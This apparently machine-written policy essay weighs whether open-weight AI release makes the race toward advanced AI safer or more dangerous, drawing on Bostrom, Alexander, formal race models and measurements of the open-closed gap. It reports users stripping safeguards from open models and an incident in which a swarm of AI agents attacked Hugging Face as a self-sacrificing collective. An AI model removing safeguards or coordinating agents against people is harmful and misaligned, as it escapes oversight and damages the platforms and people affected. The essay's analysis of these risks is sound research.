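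The Regulatory Review lists several differences between Linux and Meta's Llama models. Linux had no large technology company behind it, whereas Meta controls Llama. Meta also keeps its training data private, and the Llama 4 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Corporate backing is the weakest objection to the comparison, because companies such as IBM later paid many engineers to work on Linux without taking it over.

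The licence matters more because it determines whether companies must share their improvements. Anyone who distributes a modified version of Linux must also publish its source code, so improvements tend to become available to everyone. Many open-weight licences have no such rule, and OpenAI never planned one, as Altman told Levy in 2015 that people who repurposed its work would not have to share the result. Without that requirement, a company can improve an open model and sell it as a closed one.

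Linux and open-weight AI differ most in the cost of developing the next version. A programmer with an ordinary computer can fix one part of Linux and send in the change, and if a company that pays for Linux development withdraws, others can carry on from the last version. People who have a model's weights can also keep using and adapting them, but Konwinski estimates that making a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. Chatham House, which wants governments to treat the decentralisation of AI as a goal comparable to antitrust policy, concedes that creating new models is "prohibitively expensive" for most groups. It expects smaller companies to earn money by adapting existing ones. Open weights therefore let many more people use and modify AI than can build new frontier models.

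Open models depend on companies that can afford to train them, and those companies can change their minds about openness. OpenAI did, saying in 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", as quoted by Chatham House. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source would keep power from being concentrated in a few companies, according to Fortune (2025), but a year later he was more cautious about what Meta would release. In an August 2026 essay, he promised that Meta would resume releasing some open models. Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough to run on a personal computer, came out the same day.

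Konwinski prefers to compare AI with the internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could use. Mozilla makes a similar comparison with web browsers. These examples show that an industry can share its foundations even when its leading companies would rather own them, but adopting a protocol costs almost nothing, unlike AI research. Konwinski recognises this difference, which is why he calls for a well-funded research commons.

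### What the supporters stand to gain

Many of the companies calling for openness would profit from it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when thousands of organisations run their own. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that models run on, and many of the start-ups that signed the letter would otherwise pay OpenAI or Anthropic for access. Konwinski's company also signed. The letter also defends distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation mostly helps companies that are behind. Zuckerberg defends it too, and Chan and Ortutay note that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

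These interests may explain why the letter makes the power argument but not the prize argument. It says open weights will spread the gains of AI, speed up innovation and extend American leadership, but it never suggests that companies should or will slow down. Google and OpenAI could sign without giving up their closed models, since the letter asks governments to avoid premature restrictions and doesn't require companies to release anything.

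Companies that sell closed models have their own interests. Krikorian observes that the loudest safety arguments against openness came around the time models became cheap, which he attributes to incentives, not a conspiracy. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg about open source but doubts that Meta should supply it. He told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI that Meta had designed, only Meta would benefit, even if every part of it were open.

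## Why might open release make the race tighter?

The prize argument is about how much each competitor gains by hurrying, assuming the number of competitors is fixed. But open releases can bring in new competitors and narrow the gaps between existing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, examined this possibility in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which he believed was the first academic paper directly on the subject.

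Bostrom mostly uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and research ideas. This is closer to strictly open-source AI than to open weights, so his argument applies less strongly to most of today's open models.

### How shared methods close the gaps

A developer can get ahead through better algorithms, better data or more computing power. If all developers publish their algorithms and code, they differ only in data and computing power. Bostrom therefore expects more groups to work near the frontier and to finish closer together.

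Bostrom is less sure that openness would make advanced AI arrive sooner. A company that chose to publish more would probably speed up the field a little, because others could avoid repeating its work. A rule that forced every company to share might slow the field, because companies would earn less from new ideas and so might spend less on research. He also cites an economic model in which even inventions given away voluntarily can slow growth, because they crowd out too much commercial research. This resembles the prize effect across a whole industry. But he expects any change in speed to be modest, and worries more about how close the race is.

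His main reason is that a developer may need to pause. Suppose an AI is fully working, but designing and testing a way to control it will take another six months. This work may have to wait until the system is finished because it depends on the system's details. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, and a less careful rival may decide what happens next.

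Extra competitors make this worse even if most of them are careful. Suppose each developer near the frontier has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to wait, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is then 14 per cent with three developers and 79 per cent with thirty.

If every closed laboratory stopped for six months while Moonshot kept up its pace, Moonshot would go from about three months behind to about three months ahead. But Moonshot might slow down, because open developers learn a good deal from closed models, partly through distillation.

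Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level with each other, so neither could stop for six months without falling behind, even if no open models existed. Open release can still make it harder for them to stop together, because an agreement among a few closed companies would no longer be enough.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators continuous access. But his proposed limits on the speed of progress depend on coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide. Bostrom's argument would lead one to expect this from a company without a comfortable lead. (OpenAI did pause some work on its own in 2026, but for weeks, not six months.)

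Making an AI safe can also reduce its performance. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or that lacks some of its abilities. A developer with a large lead could accept this handicap until researchers found safeguards that reduced performance less, but a developer in a close race would fall behind. Bostrom adds that the leader might use the time to arrange worldwide coordination against less safe systems. Everyone else would then have to trust the leader with a great deal of power, which supporters of openness want to avoid.

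### Who gains influence if nobody can monopolise AI

Bostrom accepts the power argument's main claim, that a closer race makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future and more likely that many people's preferences will shape it. He also thinks openness could ease the race if it led developers to expect a full share of AI's benefits even after losing. Companies would then relax because they had less reason to fear losing, whereas in the prize argument they relax because winning is worth less.

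Openness might also strengthen or weaken those who are already powerful, depending on what is scarce. If methods are public and hardware is scarce, influence over AI will roughly follow existing wealth and political power, because money buys hardware and governments can control some of it. Bostrom notes that some people may prefer this to rule by whichever laboratory happens to make a breakthrough.

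Openness helps small groups if ideas are scarce and hardware is plentiful. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model. To add numbers to it, suppose each researcher has about a 2 per cent chance a year of finding any particular idea, and advanced AI requires three ideas. The table shows the chances of success within five years.

| | Must find all three ideas | Others have published two |
|---|---|---|
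| One researcher | Under 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Team of twenty | 65% | 86% |

The team's advantage falls from about 750:1 to about 9:1. Sharing could therefore still let a small group take control of the future, if it found the last idea and had enough hardware to use it.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that bear on whether methods or hardware are scarce. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He credits rapid algorithmic progress. If a better method can replace so much hardware, publishing it would help many developers who could never afford the largest training runs.

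But companies also need hardware to find better methods. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers must run experiments to learn which of their ideas work. In one formula he uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both doubles it.

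Some methods are also useful mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A small laboratory that read about the technique would gain little from it.

Kaplan's figures therefore suggest that finding good ideas takes far more resources than reusing them. They don't show that ideas have replaced hardware as the scarce resource. If so, publication would help followers catch up more than it would help them take the lead, and the race would become closer while the richest companies kept their advantage in finding the next idea.

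The figures also weaken the common assumption that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use published algorithms. The forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that one proposed international agreement would make algorithms public on that assumption. If dangerous models need less hardware than the agreement's designers assumed, more clusters could escape notice.

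### When the most careless developer sets the pace

Scott Alexander made a related argument in *Should AI Be Open?*, within days of OpenAI's launch in December 2015. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping tests saves time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and give her enough of a lead to test properly. But if she publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it, run it on his supercomputer and switch it on while she is still testing.

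Bostrom's careless rival is a capable developer close behind the leader. Under open release, Dr. Amoral needs only enough hardware to use what others have discovered, so everyone else has to move as fast as the most careless person with a supercomputer.

The story depends on AI improving very suddenly and being very hard to control. Alexander thought researchers might need only a few basic principles to build an AI as clever as a cow, and more computing power might then make it smarter than humans within weeks. Researchers would learn little from testing the cow-level system about its successor, which would have far more options. Other people's AIs would offer no protection, because there would be hardly any time to use them.

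AI has developed more gradually than that since 2015. Several companies have stayed close together for years, and nobody has turned a downloaded model into a superintelligence by adding hardware. This supports the slower scenario, in which Alexander agrees that openness makes sense. But development is speeding up. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Amodei attributes the industry's recent acceleration mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. A doubling in a year is much slower than a jump within weeks, but it moves towards the situation Alexander feared.

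Alexander also thought OpenAI's founders exaggerated the danger of monopoly. People once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and governments can break up or regulate a company that grows too strong. His argument is weaker if a government itself controls the AI. He cites the United States, which bombed two cities while it alone had nuclear weapons but otherwise made little use of its advantage, and one case is weak evidence that the next monopolist can be trusted.

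On 2 January 2016, soon after the essay appeared, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent it to OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court documents. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that it made sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should share the benefits but OpenAI did not have to share the science, although doing so helped recruitment in the short term. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI has since published Sutskever's remark to show that Musk never expected it to give away AGI.

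Bostrom considered the same plan of starting open and closing later. Early openness does little harm, because most early ideas will have spread anyway by the time the race becomes dangerous. But a developer that can close whenever it likes has not committed to sharing advanced AI, so its early openness offers little protection against monopoly. Less than a month after OpenAI's public launch, Sutskever and Musk agreed that it could close later, which is a good reason to doubt similar promises of openness from other companies.

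### Would many AIs check one another?

Altman answered the danger of a "Dr. Evil" by arguing that many AIs would restrain the few that bad actors controlled. Bostrom thinks a similar argument about AIs that escape control is "quite problematic". Having many AIs doesn't ensure that any of them will protect people. He notes that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once shared the planet with them.

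The AIs might also fail together, because openness makes developers more likely to build on the same code and so to share its flaws. A hundred AIs with a shared flaw offer much less protection than a hundred independent designs. Openness may produce more developers but less variety, and Bostrom considers its net effect on diversity unclear. A single developer could at least make its AIs equally strong, although they would probably be even more alike.

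Even well-matched AIs could interact in unexpected ways, as simple trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices. They might also cooperate against people. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. One company ran all of those agents, so the incident is weak evidence of how AIs with rival owners would behave. It is still a reason not to assume that separate AIs will restrain each other just because there are many of them.

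Bostrom says the idea could work if different owners gave their AIs different goals and no AI or coalition were strong enough to seize control. The AIs would then compete to offer people good terms, much as companies do. But he doubts that this balance would last without a state able to enforce the law on the AIs, because one of them might make a breakthrough that put it far ahead. Without such a state, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sided with a strong power for safety. If he is right, the balance requires a powerful government, which supporters of the idea such as Marc Andreessen also distrust.

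### Copies that nobody can recall

Altman's answer also depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers. Bostrom imagines an organism that is cheap to engineer, devastating to the environment, and prohibitively expensive to guard against. The more independent groups can make it, the more likely it is that at least one will release it, through malice or by accident, and the other groups' responsible behavior would not prevent the harm.

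A February 2026 essay, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, explains why open weights make such misuse harder to prevent. Users can train away a model's safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do on their own hardware. The developer cannot refuse access to dangerous people or recall the weights if it discovers a danger after release.

People already remove these safeguards routinely. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found thousands of open models on Hugging Face that users had modified to remove the safeguards. Doing so takes little money or skill. Some of these users may only want a model that refuses fewer harmless requests, so it doesn't follow that many of them mean harm.

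Supporters of openness reply that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. OpenAI applied this test to gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. It first trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to see how much harm a determined user could do with it. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed.

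The principle is sound, because keeping a model closed achieves little if criminals can download an equivalent one. But Özcan and colleagues object that each release raises the baseline against which the next is judged. If ten successive releases each added 5 per cent to the danger, none might seem substantial, but together they would add 63 per cent. Comparisons with closed models also need care, because criminals cannot remove a closed model's safeguards as easily or use it without the owner's monitoring. The test also does not measure the effect on the race, and a release that gives criminals almost nothing new may still help several laboratories to catch up.

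### What a closed leader does with its lead

Bostrom and Alexander show that a lead gives a developer the chance to be careful. Supporters of openness reply that the developer may instead spend the extra months building the next model.

The record so far is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't. He adds that by trying to lead on safety while racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race too.

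Outsiders have trouble judging such claims because companies keep the evidence secret. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". In the autumn of 2026, the company gave the independent evaluator METR access to judge how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal which of them depended on redacted material, but readers could not check its reasoning.

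Secrecy has also led to poorly targeted rules. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that laboratories usually hide how much computing power they use in training, for competitive reasons. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much Anthropic used. He warned that a rule covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could miss some powerful ones, and said that such a threshold had excluded the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

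These are strong reasons to demand more information from closed companies, but they don't require the companies to release their models. Bostrom separates openness about safety methods, goals and plans, which he mostly welcomes, from openness about code and algorithms, which he expects to tighten the race. Embedded evaluators could check a company's safety work without giving its methods to rivals. But the two kinds of openness are hard to separate in practice. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's evidence because the evidence could speed up other developers. The closer those developers are to catching up, the more the company has to lose by letting the public see how it works.

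## What does a formal model of the race predict when more developers can compete?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published four years before Bostrom's paper on openness, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to get ahead by neglecting safety. Open release could change the number of teams, the differences between them and how bad it is to lose, and the model's formula shows how these factors combine. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not write the model to settle whether AI should be open.

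### How the model works

Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so if the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

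A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage equal to the full capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. When µ = 6, the advantage is only a sixth of that gap.

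In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then all alike, so they choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains se whenever the shortcut turns a defeat into a victory. On average it gains εse/µ.
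- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe by ε. On average it loses ε/n.

Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en. If µ is en or more, shortcuts gain too little to be worthwhile, and the risk is zero. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Adding teams reduces the expected loss from a shortcut without changing the gain, because a team that will probably lose the race anyway puts less at risk by being careless.

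### What the teams know about one another

If each team knows only its own capability x, strong teams choose more safety than weak ones. A team chooses a safety level of s = x/t, where t = en − e + 1, or complete safety if x is above t. The risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)t) when µ is below t, and (t/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) otherwise.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up, whose capability is lower by a gap Δ. To match the leader's score, the runner-up must choose a safety level Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then get s − Δ from winning and s(1 − e) from letting the leader win, so it gives up if se is no more than Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and e = 1, it chooses 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e,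 and 1 − µ[1 − (1 − e/µ)ⁿ⁺¹]/(e(n + 1)) otherwise.

The table gives the risk of disaster for two sets of values.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 1: two teams | µ = 1, e = 1: five teams | µ = 6, e = 0.5: two teams | µ = 6, e = 0.5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

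More teams usually mean more risk, but when µ = 6 and teams know only their own capability, five teams create less risk than two because the winner is more likely to be capable enough to be careful. With two teams, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5. The winner is below that level only if both teams are, and the chance of that is 1 in 16. With five teams, any team below 3 takes risks, but the chance that all five are below 3 is only 1 in 32. When the winner does take risks, the average risk also falls, from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

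With e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8 and the teams keep their capabilities hidden. If the capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8.1 to 18.7 per cent.

### Open release in the formula

Open release could raise n by letting more groups compete. It may also reduce µ, because teams that use the same algorithms differ less in capability. Halving µ from 1 to 0.5 raises the no-information risk from 50 to 75 per cent for two teams with e = 1. Open release also reveals capability, since anyone can test a published model. But it may lower e if losers can use the winner's work. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity.

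When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends only on en/µ. Ten teams with e = 0.2 therefore run the same risk as two teams with e = 1, because en is 2 in both cases. If openness multiplies the number of teams by five, it must cut enmity to a fifth to keep the risk the same. If it also halves µ, it must cut enmity to a tenth.

The break-even point is lower still if openness also reveals every team's capability. With µ = 1, enmity among the ten teams would have to fall to about 0.15 instead of 0.2. The drop is larger in the exceptional case, where two secretive teams with µ = 6 and e = 0.5 become five teams that can all see one another's capabilities. Enmity would then have to fall tenfold, to about 0.05, to keep the risk at 2.1 per cent.

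These figures may exaggerate the effect of open release. Closed companies already reveal much about their capabilities, because outsiders can test the models they sell access to. The formula also treats newcomers as being as likely to lead as existing teams, although a group that has just downloaded someone else's model is in a much weaker position. If capabilities are public, a newcomer that cannot reach the top two does not affect the leader's choice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) predicts that open weights will increase competition among companies that build applications, but calls the effect on the number of model developers uncertain.

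### A smaller prize or a less painful defeat

In the formula, the prize argument can work only through enmity, e. If a company values winning at W, losing to a safe rival at L, and a disaster at D, its enmity is (W − L)/(W − D).

| | W | L | D | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize, nothing for losers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller prize, nothing for losers | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller prize, losers benefit too | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0.25 |
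| Large prize, disaster far worse than losing | 100 | 0 | −900 | 0.1 |
| Smaller prize, disaster far worse than losing | 40 | 0 | −900 | 0.04 |

If losing is as bad for a company as a disaster, shrinking the prize has no effect. A careless winner loses the prize when its AI fails, so a smaller prize reduces both what a company can gain from shortcuts and what it can lose by taking them. The smaller prize worked in the earlier example only because accidents harmed the companies by a fixed amount, regardless of the prize's size.

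Enmity falls much further if losers also benefit, and Bostrom thought openness might ease the race in this way. A hospital or small software company benefits as soon as it can download the winner's model. But a frontier company that has spent billions on hardware may go bankrupt if it loses, even if it can download the same model. Open release could therefore reduce enmity less among frontier companies, where carelessness matters most, than among other organizations.

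A smaller prize helps if companies think a disaster would be far worse than losing, but the table shows that their enmity is already low in that case. This fits Tegmark's effort to convince companies of the danger, which could lower enmity without adding competitors.

### When luck helps to decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect the outcome. In its two-player model, a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves the odds of winning. At zero, each player has an even chance whatever it does, so neither has any reason to neglect safety. As decisiveness grows, small leads matter more and the race usually becomes more dangerous.

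Luck also changes the effect of revealing capabilities. In a highly decisive race, two players who learn that they are close will cut corners. In a less decisive one, public information is safer than secrecy because it stops players from wrongly believing that they are behind. For one set of values, the effect reverses when a lead of 0.1 gives the leader odds of about 1.8 to 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, compared with 40 of its own.

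In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say that leading AI laboratories published their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. They attribute this to uncertainty about how to make progress. But they wrote when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and they expect races to become more decisive as the goal gets closer. Their case for revealing capabilities is therefore weaker in late 2026 than it was then.

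They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each player benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. With two players, µ = 1, e = 1, no luck and no information about capabilities, the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. This version suits open models better than the original, because many groups besides the developer will modify and run them.

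Even so, race models cover only harm that developers cause. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks who gains when a company releases a finished model. Commey assumes, for illustration, that skilled attackers would take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After a year, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still have no substitute, so release would help a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers. But it would help amateur criminals most, since they have hardly any other way to get such a model. Commey notes that Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) instead treat openness as a choice that developers make during the race.

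### Sharing safety work, and sharing on conditions

In the 2013 model, one team's safety discovery cannot help another, although supporters of open source count such help among its main benefits. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe addressed this possibility in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how competition could cancel the benefit. Suppose a company accepts a 10 per cent risk, and a published method halves the risk of its current system. The company can now build a more powerful system at the same 10 per cent risk, and it may have to if its rivals do.

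Shared safety work reduces risk if companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they have no room to take extra risks. It also helps if a safety discovery is large enough to bring them to that limit. Companies are most likely to cancel out small safety improvements by taking more risks, especially if they had been fairly careful before.

Openness may also help by letting a lagging competitor catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a capable laggard in a bitter rivalry will gamble on an unsafe technology, so helping it catch up reduces the shared risk. If the rivalry is only moderate, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so helping it makes the race more dangerous.

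Nobody has tested the effect of extra competitors well. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of Fernández Domingos and Han's race game in groups of up to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models that could recite the rules lost track of the game or miscalculated payoffs. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory. They also point out that the earlier finding about human players who fell behind came from exploratory analysis, so it needs a planned test.

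The 2013 model also has a single round, which rules out bargains that depend on future behaviour. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain of this kind, in which a laggard gives up a dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They compare it with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, because the leader can stop sharing and the laggard can start racing again. If the rewards of winning are high, it works only when the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. Open release shares knowledge unconditionally, so a leader that has already published its discoveries cannot withhold them from a laggard that breaks its promise.

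Repeated play can also make a joint pause possible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched companies both pause if their systems are only slightly more capable than safety methods can handle, but race if the systems are far beyond that point. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they can't see clearly what their rivals are doing, each keeps going in the hope that another will quit first. Open release lets rivals see a company's published models, but not what it is training in private.

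*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) formalizes Bostrom's point about pausing alone. In its model, a follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader. Open release would speed up that spread.

### Complete openness and partial openness

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models open source directly and finds that it could end the race. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all.

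| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, if a lead matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three, if a lead earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule, or with ideal open source | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

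These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan takes the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that three laboratories spend half their computing power on research. Comparing the cases is more informative than any single figure.

Gan defines ideal open source as every laboratory publishing its capability findings immediately. All of them then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. If only one of three laboratories does research, the whole industry advances a third as far as it would if all three did, and the danger grows by a third as much. Each laboratory therefore weighs speed against danger exactly as the three would if they decided together.

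Actual releases fall short of this. A laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long. In Gan's model, a three-month lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.25, and a year's lead by 2.5. Laboratories can also keep some research private, as the leading companies do with their best models and methods. Published findings also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

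Partial openness can still help if it reduces competitive pressure more than extra laboratories increase it. In Gan's model, a laboratory slows down only if a month's delay would reduce the danger by more than a hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race. For N laboratories, the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is the effect of a lead on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month with two laboratories, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four.

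If openness halved κ, the same formula would give a hurdle of 7.8 per cent with six laboratories and 8.5 per cent with seven. The industry could grow from three laboratories to six, but not to seven, without racing harder. This calculation assumes that each extra laboratory takes over part of a fixed total danger. If each one adds new danger instead, the total risk can rise even when every laboratory slows down.

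Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors raise the risk, but for a different reason. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Mergers therefore improve welfare in some cases, although they would concentrate power in fewer companies.

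## How far have open models spread capability and power?

Race models do not specify how far apart the competitors are. Epoch AI, Mozilla and Raschka measured the gap between open and closed models in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The table shows how long the best open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier performance.

| Measured by | What they compared | Lag of open models |
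|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | An index of many benchmarks, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | The length of the tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Another index of benchmarks, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

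### Why the measurements differ

For each day of its study, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The time since that date is the day's lag. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models. If they had to score higher outright, the average lag would be six months. An earlier Epoch study put the average at three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models had slipped back slightly.

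Raschka measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on his index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. A model that arrives 64 days behind and stays the best open one for six months ends up about 246 days behind, with an average lag of about five months. Release-day figures therefore understate how far behind open models usually are. They also show no steady trend, since Llama 3.1 arrived 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days behind in 2026.

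Mozilla started from METR's tests, which measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculates that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When a closed model reaches 12 hours, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, the best open model has a horizon of about seven hours.

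Mozilla also found that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months. The trends may not hold, though, because open developers learn partly from closed models and would have less to learn from them as the gap narrowed.

The private benchmarks may best show how models cope with unfamiliar work, because developers can tune a model to public questions. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests. But the 17-benchmark study had only about 110 data points, so its estimate of a longer lag is rough.

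An average also hides large differences between skills. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered a ranking of website coding in first place. But in a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41 per cent. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

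### Models that companies hold back

Outsiders can only score models they can test. If a company uses a new model privately for two months before selling it, an open model that looks three months behind is five months behind what the company has. If the company never sells the model, the gap in that period may not show up in an index.

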